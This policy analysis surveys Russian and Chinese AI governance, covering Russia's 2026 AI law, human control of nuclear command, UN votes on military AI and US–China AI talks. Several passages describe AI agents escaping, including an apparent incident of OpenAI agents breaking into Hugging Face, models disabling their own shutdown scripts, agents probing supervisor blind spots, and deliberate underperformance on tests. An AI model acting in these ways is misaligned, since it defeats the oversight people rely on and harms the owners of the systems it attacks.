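The closest Russian counterpart to the Chinese scientists' warnings came from Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In September 2026 he said that people would find AI harder and harder to control, and that one AI system should therefore control another, "and perhaps a third", according to Sputnik Serbia (2026). He also wanted rules for the development of machine learning and careful analysis of weaknesses in the software that language models depend on. The Academy is a state institution, but its president does not set policy.

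Researchers elsewhere take the idea of AI supervising AI seriously, because an AI agent can do more in a minute than a person can check in a day. Whether it works depends on how the supervisors fail. Suppose a supervising model misses one harmful action in ten. Adding a second supervisor that makes its mistakes independently would reduce this to one in a hundred, but adding one with the same blind spot would not reduce it at all. This is a practical problem in Russia, where developers often start from the same foreign open models. A capable agent would also look for the blind spot, and the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part, makes it unsafe to assume that one agent will report another.

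Krasnikov preferred Russian models but accepted foreign ones if they were reliable, a less strict position than the president's. His proposal leaves open who would watch the last supervisor in the chain and what a person could do after receiving its alarm.

### What the 2026 law covers

On 26 July 2026 Putin signed Russia's first law on AI. It applies to "large foundation models", defined as programs with at least one billion parameters that perform many intellectual tasks at a level comparable to a person's. Ordinary phones can run models of that size, so the law does not single out frontier AI, whereas the capability threshold TC260 proposed would have.

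Its main new feature is two categories of AI model, sovereign and national. A sovereign model is one that a Russian company develops, fully controls at every stage and hosts in Russian data centres. A national model may contain foreign components under an open licence. Both must pass a check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", and their developers gain access to state support and state data, according to RIA Novosti (2026). The government may also decide where organisations can use only sovereign or national models. Interfax gives state information systems as an example.

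"Control" has a narrow meaning in this law. A Russian company controls a model if it owns the code, can reproduce the model and decides where it runs. A model that meets these conditions could still disable its own shutdown script. The related Russian noun, *kontrol*, usually means checking or supervision more than command, so a Russian phrase about human *kontrol* may mean only that a person monitors the system.

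The law also requires sites and apps with more than 500,000 daily users to let people label material made with AI, according to RTVI's report (2026). Most of the law took effect on 1 September, but the provisions on labels and the government's detailed powers take effect on 1 March 2027. Press accounts list no duty to test a model for deception, to keep a means of stopping it or to report that it has escaped.

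An older and weaker document comes closer to addressing loss of control. In October 2021, Sberbank, Yandex and other companies signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in Moscow, with government support. Under its clause on recursive self-improvement, companies are to work together to identify threats from strong AI, and the state is to control the use of such systems. Russian companies thus acknowledged this risk five years before TC260 described it as already visible. The clause sets no tests or deadlines, and summaries of the 2026 law do not include it.

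### Sovereignty or loss of control

Fear of dependence clearly dominates Russia's position. It is backed by a law, a strategy, subsidies and a November request for more legislation, while concern about runaway agents has so far produced a few sentences and a request to industry. The state news agency TASS reflected this priority when it compiled the key statements from the AI Journey speech. It included the foreign "button", foreign values and cyberattacks, but left out the remark about agents that bypass restrictions.

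Russia's experience explains the order of these concerns. According to Moscow 24 (2026), Putin introduced the "button" by recalling that foreign partners had left the Russian market and caused difficulties for businesses. Russian managers remember software that stopped working in 2022, but none of them is known to have lost control of an AI agent on a comparable scale.

Depending on foreign models is arguably a loss of control too, but the two fears lead to opposite designs. A developer's ability to halt every copy of a misbehaving model remotely is a useful safeguard against loss of control, but it also lets a foreign developer cut off a country that depends on the model. Russia could accept the shutdown rule that scientists proposed at Ditchley Park for models that a Russian company can switch off by itself, but it would probably see the same power in the hands of a San Francisco company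 as a threat.

Putin's AI speeches changed in 2026. In reports of his speeches from 2023 to 2025, he talks about monopoly, values and adoption. In 2026 he spoke twice within two months about systems acting on their own judgement or getting round their limits, after a summer in which such incidents were in the news. He or his speechwriters had evidently noticed. But these were only speeches, and the incidents embarrassed American companies. Rules that obliged Sberbank to keep a person in charge of its own agents, and to report when an agent got round its limits, would be much better evidence of concern, because they would cost a state-controlled company money.

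### What a small industry changes

Russia's two main developers, Yandex and Sberbank, are well behind the American and Chinese leaders. Tatar-inform (2026) reports that even GigaChat, which Sberbank built from scratch, runs on American chips that reach Russia through parallel imports, without the maker's consent. A frontier model that escapes in the next few years is therefore much more likely to come from California or Hangzhou than from Moscow. The United States and China could leave Russia out of an agreement to limit the training of such models and lose little. Russia has little to offer in that negotiation, which may be one reason it prefers the General Assembly, where every state has one vote.

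An escaped AI agent, wherever it was built, could rent or break into servers in Russia as easily as in Germany, and the sanctions that keep Western companies out of Russia would slow down anyone trying to trace it there. Its victims could include a Russian hospital or power company. A Russian firm could also be running an altered copy of an open model in a data centre closed to foreign engineers.

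One benefit of sovereign models is that if ministries in Moscow run different software from ministries elsewhere, a single defect is less likely to disable all of them on the same day. Putin's remarks on unapproved tools suggest that the separation is less complete than lawmakers intended. Also, fewer outsiders can look for faults in a model that only Russians use.

Russia's cyber forces are among the most capable in the world, which matters more in an emergency than Russia's place in any AI ranking. They have already had trouble containing their software. In 2017 the NotPetya program, which the United States and Britain attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about ten billion dollars of damage by American estimates. It also infected the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Moscow denies responsibility. NotPetya was not AI, and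 its developers had given it no good way of stopping. An AI agent that could choose its own targets would be harder to recall. A foreign government that found one in its networks, with Russian addresses in the logs, would remember NotPetya when deciding whether to believe the attack was an accident.

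## Human control of nuclear and autonomous weapons

Governments have come closest to a shared rule on human control of AI where nuclear weapons are concerned. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined that statement. A year later, none of the three countries, the United States, China and Russia, supported a UN resolution that also asked for human control over the rest of the nuclear command system.

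### How AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and orders their use. AI could help with early warning by distinguishing real missile launches from glare, space rockets and sensor faults. It could analyse data from radars, satellites and spies to estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land. It could advise a leader by ranking possible responses and predicting the enemy's next move. It could also give the launch order itself.

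Human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons covers only the final decision to launch. A president who personally orders a strike meets that standard, even if AI detected the attack, estimated its size and recommended the response. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so the president would have minutes to decide and no independent way to check the AI's assessment.

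Analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, say AI might be wrong in a nuclear crisis. Engineers have very little data on nuclear attacks to train a model on, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the model ignores certain threats. Officers under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

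Even a very accurate warning system can mislead people who are free to overrule it. Suppose it never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. About 100 of every 101 alarms would then be false. A leader who knows this would wait for more evidence, but one told only that an almost perfect system has detected missiles might not. The numbers are invented, but any warning system has this problem because real attacks are so rare.

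AI could also make false alarms rarer, which is one reason militaries want it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network of American, Chinese and Russian writing on the subject. Chinese sources stress better strategic early warning, command decisions and missile guidance. Russian sources describe AI that already supports daily activities and combat management, and a potential use in planning retaliation. The comparison does not show what any government has installed. Chinese strategists also warn against relying too much on such systems.

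### The Lima statement

The White House readout of 16 November 2024 said that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It added that they wanted to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. China's readout repeated the point about nuclear weapons, according to press accounts at the time. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quoted the phrase as an affirmation by both the United States and China.

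Western governments had already promised more. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain promised the same year that its politicians would control its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its forces used. The two countries and France then jointly promised, in a text for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to early warning and advice, at least where a government considers them critical.

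China was slow to agree even to the narrower wording. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, press reports predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but none followed. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western commitments. Two months later, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. In September it attended a summit on military AI in Seoul but did not endorse the closing document, which about 60 countries supported.

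Beijing is generally wary of nuclear talks with Washington because the American arsenal is several times larger than its own, and it fears that limits or disclosures would preserve that advantage. The Lima sentence neither limits weapons nor requires disclosure, which may explain why Xi could accept it while the arms control talks stayed suspended.

The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence that China fears losing control of AI than its subject suggests. Neither China nor the United States is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Communist Party has always insisted on commanding the army, and a leader who won't share the launch decision with his generals is unlikely to give it to software. Xi could have agreed to the statement solely to keep that decision in his own hands.

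The statement also leaves several things open:

- **Definition.** Neither government explained what human control requires. A leader who debates the evidence with advisers has it, but so, arguably, does an officer who confirms a machine's recommendation in ten seconds.
- **Verification.** Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but to check how a warning system uses AI they would have to see the software, and no nuclear power would show a rival that. Even then they could not tell whether officers really question its output.
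- **Early warning.** The sentence covers the decision but not the information on which a leader bases it.
- **Intruders.** Biden and Xi were discussing AI that a government chooses to use. They did not mention an AI agent that breaks into a nuclear network from outside, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state that found such an agent in its warning system might think an enemy was preparing a first strike.
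- **Russia.** The country with the largest nuclear arsenal took no part.

The statement was not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later, but the American position outlasted his presidency. In October 2025 Donald Trump's diplomats joined Britain and France in restating their "long-standing commitment" to human control in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which explained why the three countries had voted against a resolution on the subject.

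### Resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the resolution, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems as a whole until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they ensure this. It also asks governments to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

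The table compares how much of nuclear command each text covers.

| Stage | Lima statement | US, British and French pledge | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | No | Yes, if "critical" | Yes |
| Analysis and advice | No | Yes, if "critical" | Yes |
| Decision to use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passing on the order | Unclear | Yes, if "critical" | Yes |

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the text.

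Britain, France and the United States gave one substantive reason, that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI. The Assembly mentioned benefits, but mainly for verifying disarmament. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding text.

Russia explained its vote before the draft passed in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the Russian delegate called the resolution premature because states do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. He also objected to separating nuclear AI from wider questions of strategic stability, and wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss such sensitive matters primarily among themselves.

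The complaint about definitions is fair, and it applies equally to the Lima statement. But the delegate proposed no definition himself, although the forum allowed him to. Russia is also inconsistent about closed meetings. Its deputy foreign minister has criticised governments that discuss AI in "closed formats" when the subject is trade and development, but Russia wants a group of at most nine to discuss nuclear command.

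China also explained its abstention, but the only available account is second-hand, from RSIS, which describes China's reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. At the same committee meeting, China's delegate opposed a Japanese draft on disarmament, partly because it would turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard, whereas China wants each country to decide for itself what to disclose. China probably objected to resolution 80/23's request to publish nuclear policies for the same reason. It had also promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and supporting the resolution would have meant extending that promise to its warning systems.

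### Why the vote is a poor test

The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution on human control while repeating their earlier pledge to maintain such control. India abstained while stating that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India objected that the concepts were unclear and that the text might stigmatise a useful technology.

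The votes of the nine nuclear-armed states do not separate those that accept human control from those that do not. Five of them, the United States, Britain, France, China and India, had said that humans would decide on nuclear use despite AI, and three of those five (60%) voted against the resolution. Of the other four, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, three (75%) voted against it. If the odds that a nuclear-armed state had made the promise were even beforehand, a no vote would lower them only to 0.8:1. Nine countries are, however, a small sample.

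Voting yes also did not require supporters to change a warning system or publish a doctrine, because none of the 118 had nuclear weapons. Iran voted in favour and praised the text's firm position against delegating nuclear decisions to autonomous systems.

No government had to vote separately on the demand for human control. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, shows separate votes on only two paragraphs. One described technical faults in AI, including false outputs and intrusion by outsiders, and the other put the subject on the next year's agenda. The United States, Britain, France and Russia had requested votes on the draft. A Russian or Chinese vote against a separate paragraph on human control would have been much clearer evidence of that country's position.

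Some supporters also criticized the text. Switzerland voted for it but complained that it does not explain what human control means for nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in an effort to win over nuclear-armed states, which opposed it anyway.

The explanations are more useful than the votes. The three Western governments used theirs to restate a commitment in one sentence. Russia could have added a similar sentence without changing its vote, but it questioned whether "human control" had an agreed meaning. That is modest evidence that Russia wants to keep its options open, though a government that dislikes making nuclear promises at the UN might have done the same without any plan to use AI.

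### Autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia has opposed every General Assembly resolution on these weapons since the first in 2023, while China abstained in 2023 and 2025. The two countries differ more in the Assembly's separate votes on broader military uses of AI.

| Vote | For–against–abstaining | Russia | China |
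|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165–2–6 | Against | Not against or abstaining |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, Assembly, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Not against or abstaining |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |

Russia's main objection to the resolutions on autonomous weapons is about where states should negotiate. In 2023 it told the First Committee that the text would undermine the expert group set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), and it made the same complaint in 2024 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). Only three states voted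 against the 2024 text (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The expert group works by consensus, so Russia can block any result it dislikes there, but it can be outvoted in the General Assembly.

China also wants to keep the subject in the expert group, but it accepts the idea of a treaty. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports a binding agreement once conditions are mature. China has not specified what would make them mature, so the commitment may never take effect.

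In a 2018 position paper for the expert group, China described the weapons it would ban as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. This resembles a description of AI loss of control, and it came six years before TC260 published one for civilian systems. But a weapon would need all five features to be banned, and no sensible army would want a weapon it could never stop. The ban would therefore leave almost every real weapon legal, including a drone that chooses its own targets but can be switched off.

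The expert group still had no agreed definition in 2025. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the group's members debated the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment" and whether to limit the talks to "lethal" weapons. China, Russia, the United States and Israel insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which appears in the group's mandate. Rules restricted to lethal weapons might not cover an autonomous system that jams radars or shuts down a power grid.

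Russia has opposed even holding talks on military AI in general. In 2024 only North Korea joined it in voting against a resolution that mainly encouraged voluntary cooperation between states and asked the UN secretary-general for a report, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The 2025 resolution called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that these talks took place on 15–17 June 2026 and were the first of their kind at the UN. China is not listed among the states that opposed the text or abstained in either year, so it almost certainly voted in favour.

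The United States supported the 2024 text but opposed its successor. US diplomats argued that the new text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and American forces. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes their statement at length. The United States also voted against the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States voted the same way on these three military texts in December 2025, and China did not join them on any.

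China's votes are only slightly better evidence of concern than Russia's. Supporting three days of talks did not restrict the Chinese army, and it made China look more responsible than the United States after the United States reversed its position.

Neither China nor Russia became more receptive to the UN's wider disarmament agenda in autumn 2026. On 27 October, both voted against Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which passed 150 to 7 with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Both had also opposed the previous year's version, and China's objections then were about transparency and Japan's account of history, not AI.

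### Russian launch decisions and Perimeter

Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Putin approved a revised version on 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting. It lowered the threshold for nuclear use but did not add a commitment on AI. The closest he has come to making one was at the Valdai Club in October 2026, when he cited the Petrov example and said a person should make the final decision, but spoken answers at a conference are not a policy on nuclear command.

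Russia also has a retaliation system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. Soviet engineers built it in the 1980s in case an American strike on Moscow killed everyone with the authority to respond. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and the American journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed some of them for his book *The Dead Hand*.

According to these accounts, the system normally stays off, and the leadership switches it on in a crisis. It then looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, light and radiation, and checks whether it can still reach the General Staff. If it detects explosions and gets no reply, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can fire rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Hoffman found that the Soviet leadership considered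 a version without the officers and rejected it.

Perimeter was therefore not fully automatic in its original form, despite its reputation. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said it still existed and was on duty. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Trump in July 2025. Neither man explained how it works now. Outsiders do not know whether the officers are still part of the system, or whether modern software has replaced the old sensors' simple rules.

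Some specialists consider the system stabilising because a leader who trusts it can wait out an uncertain warning, since Russia would still be able to retaliate if the warning proved true. But the system also shows that "human control over the decision" may guarantee little. The officers in the bunker would formally decide, but almost all their information would come from the system. If an error cut them off from Moscow, they could be left with authority that nobody meant to give them.

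Poseidon, a newer weapon, raises the question of control after launch. It is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. American diplomats complained to the UN that Russia tested it while the First Committee was meeting in 2025. A human decision to launch Poseidon would satisfy the wording agreed in Lima. But radio signals travel poorly under water, so its operators might struggle to recall it during a voyage that could last days.

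### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Rediff. Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

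As Bessent described it, the agreement is broader than the one in Lima because it covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because people can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by watching a screen while a system picks targets. Bessent did not explain which military actions count as "major".

Beijing has not publicly committed itself to the agreement Bessent described, and no written statement released after the meeting includes it, according to VOA. Both governments did publish the commitment on nuclear weapons after Lima. Xi may have agreed to a general principle that Bessent then described in more detail than the conversation justified. Or Xi may have accepted the military point but preferred not to publish it, since other governments could more easily hold a published promise against the Chinese army.

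Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an opponent can. China would therefore have a practical reason to be cautious about a rule that a person must take part in every military decision, because the rule would slow some of those decisions. Liao supports the understanding but thinks governments must specify which decisions stay with people, because commanders under wartime pressure may otherwise come to rely on machine recommendations.

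American negotiators have similar reasons to leave the terms vague, since the United States voted a year earlier against UN texts on autonomous weapons and military AI. If the Chinese army fielded a swarm of drones that chose their own targets, the Americans could cite the Lima statement only if the drones carried nuclear weapons. Otherwise, they would have to rely on a television interview with the Treasury secretary.

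## Talks between the US and Chinese governments, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have held only one publicly known meeting devoted entirely to AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In 2026 they agreed to resume talks. The White House now describes a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. China has confirmed the dialogue but has been much vaguer about the channel.

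### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks when they met in California in November 2023. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi agreed to hold them that spring, and Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, announced the meeting at the end of a visit to Beijing in April. The delegations met in May, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

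According to press accounts at the time, two technology officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The leader of the Chinese delegation, Yang Tao, was a specialist in relations with the United States who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

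Each government published its own readout. The US said it had explained its approach to AI safety and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected sternly to US restrictions on China's AI industry. Both acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and neither emphasized loss of control.

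The meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or set of rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens it to setting up the table. The Americans had told reporters beforehand that they did not expect a joint text and would not negotiate over their technology controls, the subject China most wanted to discuss. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

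The choice of delegates probably hindered the Geneva talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), two American policy analysts link the lack of progress there to the makeup of the delegations, and they advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts. Diplomats can repeat their government's view of export controls without help, but they would need an engineer to discuss how a model might deceive its testers.

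Neither government has publicly explained why there was no second round of talks under Biden. According to press accounts, the two sides were still discussing one when Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024. But in July, China had suspended nuclear arms control talks and Biden had withdrawn from the presidential election. Chinese officials had little reason to make concessions to an administration with less than five months left. The two leaders agreed on the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons when they met that November, without another round of AI talks beforehand.

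### New talks in 2026

The Trump administration held no AI talks with China in its first year. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials in both countries became more worried after April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with exceptional cyberattack abilities. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and four days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop and govern the technology (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

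This agreement had little content at first. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), the leaders discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it. In July, Chow found that the governments had announced few details.

Some Americans supported the talks for reasons that had little to do with shared safety. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an event in San Francisco that dialogue lets Washington see China's successes and failures in AI. Chow quotes her asking how the United States could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read such remarks too, and they will be slower to disclose failures to people who may be looking for weaknesses.

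Chinese commentators were equally suspicious of American motives. After Reuters reported in July that the two sides would hold AI talks in September, state media and others argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). The expected agenda was frontier AI risk and the protection of intellectual property. These subjects conflict, because officials would have to share information about their models to discuss risk while accusing each other of taking such information.

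On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that its next meeting might be in two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

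The Chinese account is a short report on economic and trade consultations. It ends with a single sentence on AI, reporting that the teams also held dialogues on "AI-related issues" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). It does not mention the American proposal.

### The Washington summit

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. According to a fact sheet the administration published late the following night, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries had set up a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and would hold its next exchange by November 2026. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI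 communication channel* (2026).

The channel is more ambitious than an exchange of views. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Nobody has published an AI equivalent of the signed memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, which specified the equipment, the cable routes and each side's duty to keep its end working.

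Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, also set limits on the dialogue, writing that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China had asked for governance through the UN at Geneva, but it accepted a dialogue between two governments, which suits Washington much better. It gave up little, since it can keep promoting the UN and its own organisation in Shanghai.

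### The two sets of readouts

The table compares what each government reported after the three meetings in autumn 2026.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Dialogue established; US proposal to notify each other of incidents | The teams held dialogues on AI-related issues |
| Washington, 24 September | Super Intelligence Dialogue; next exchange by November; incident channel | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
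| Shenzhen, 19 November | People involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Communicate to guard against AI's safety risks; keep AI under human control |

The Chinese name for the dialogue comes from a 26 September statement reported by Reuters. The two sides also disagree slightly about the American name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", whereas Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. On 28 September China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

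It is less clear whether China has confirmed the incident channel in writing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the announcement to "the two governments", which suggests China has. But the article links only to the White House fact sheet and does not quote a Chinese text on the channel. Xinhua's accounts of the New York and Shenzhen talks do not mention one.

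There are several possible reasons for this. China may have accepted the idea in principle and be waiting to settle the details. It may regard the channel as an American proposal still under discussion. Or it may prefer to limit its readouts to principles, as it did after earlier meetings. The first explanation seems most likely, because Beijing has not denied the channel in the weeks since the White House announced it, and Chinese spokesmen are usually quick to correct American claims they dislike.

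China would also have trouble naming a contact, since its national emergency plan puts nobody in charge of AI. The foreign ministry talks to Washington, the CAC receives reports of network incidents, and He Lifeng, who discussed AI with Bessent, is responsible for trade. Until China's leaders choose one of them, an American official with an urgent warning would not know whom to call, even if the two governments had agreed to set up a channel.

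Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the two countries could set up such a channel without first trusting each other, because it only requires them to admit that they share vulnerabilities. He told Lim and Kok that contact points, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. His argument is a good one, because rivals who trusted each other completely would not suspect each other of an attack and so would have less need for a channel.

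A hotline between the two governments would still depend on trust. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, told them that the two governments could easily set up a notification system and that the real question was whether they would use it. Lim and Kok add that the proposal leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap because, as Triolo has argued, a notification procedure can work only if companies must first report serious incidents domestically.

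At the September meetings, the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. Those channels could help if an AI agent broke into a military network, though an officer trained to discuss ships and aircraft might not know what to ask about software.

### Bessent's speech on testing

Bessent described the dialogue most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American group that promotes ties between the two countries. He said the two sides were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to share practices for keeping human judgment in command.

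The plan to share testing practices bears most directly on loss of control. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a good way to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. The laboratory could share the method without revealing how capable its own models are. American developers could then use it on their models, which would also benefit China, because an agent that escapes in California can attack servers in Hangzhou.

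Other tests are harder to share. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's computers, evaluators build realistic targets and work out which tools and instructions bring out the model's full ability. A foreign army could use the same work to attack a real one. Developers who know exactly how a rival government tests for danger could also train their models to pass. The two countries would therefore probably begin by sharing general methods.

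The two governments may also struggle to find suitable people for this work. The American government's testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips. In China, several state institutes can test models, but none has the authority to speak for the government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each side needs institutions that can define risk thresholds, evaluate capabilities and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and start with misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It includes loss of control only as a possible later subject, together with AI systems that improve themselves.

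That order would be politically sensible, since both governments fear hackers and terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander also want a narrow agenda that covers cyber threats, weapons and failures of AI reliability. They advise the governments to exchange technical practices without negotiating an agreement, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. This would protect the talks from the disputes that stalled the Geneva talks. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been openly released, so a dialogue on loss of control could not avoid open-source policy for long.

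Bessent spoke only of testing models before release. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so governments that copied each other's tests without sharing ways to contain the models could make such an incident more likely.

### The exchange due by November

Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The Korea Times had already suggested that the exchange promised by November was probably this meeting. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, trade, Taiwan and Iran. Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

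If the leaders' conversation counts as the exchange, the governments met their deadline. English-language press reports describe no separate session of officials or specialists in November. They also don't identify an office that runs the incident channel, a threshold for using it or a case in which either side has used it. Governments sometimes hold such meetings quietly, so a session may have taken place. But a channel meant to calm a sudden crisis needs officials on both sides to know about it in advance.

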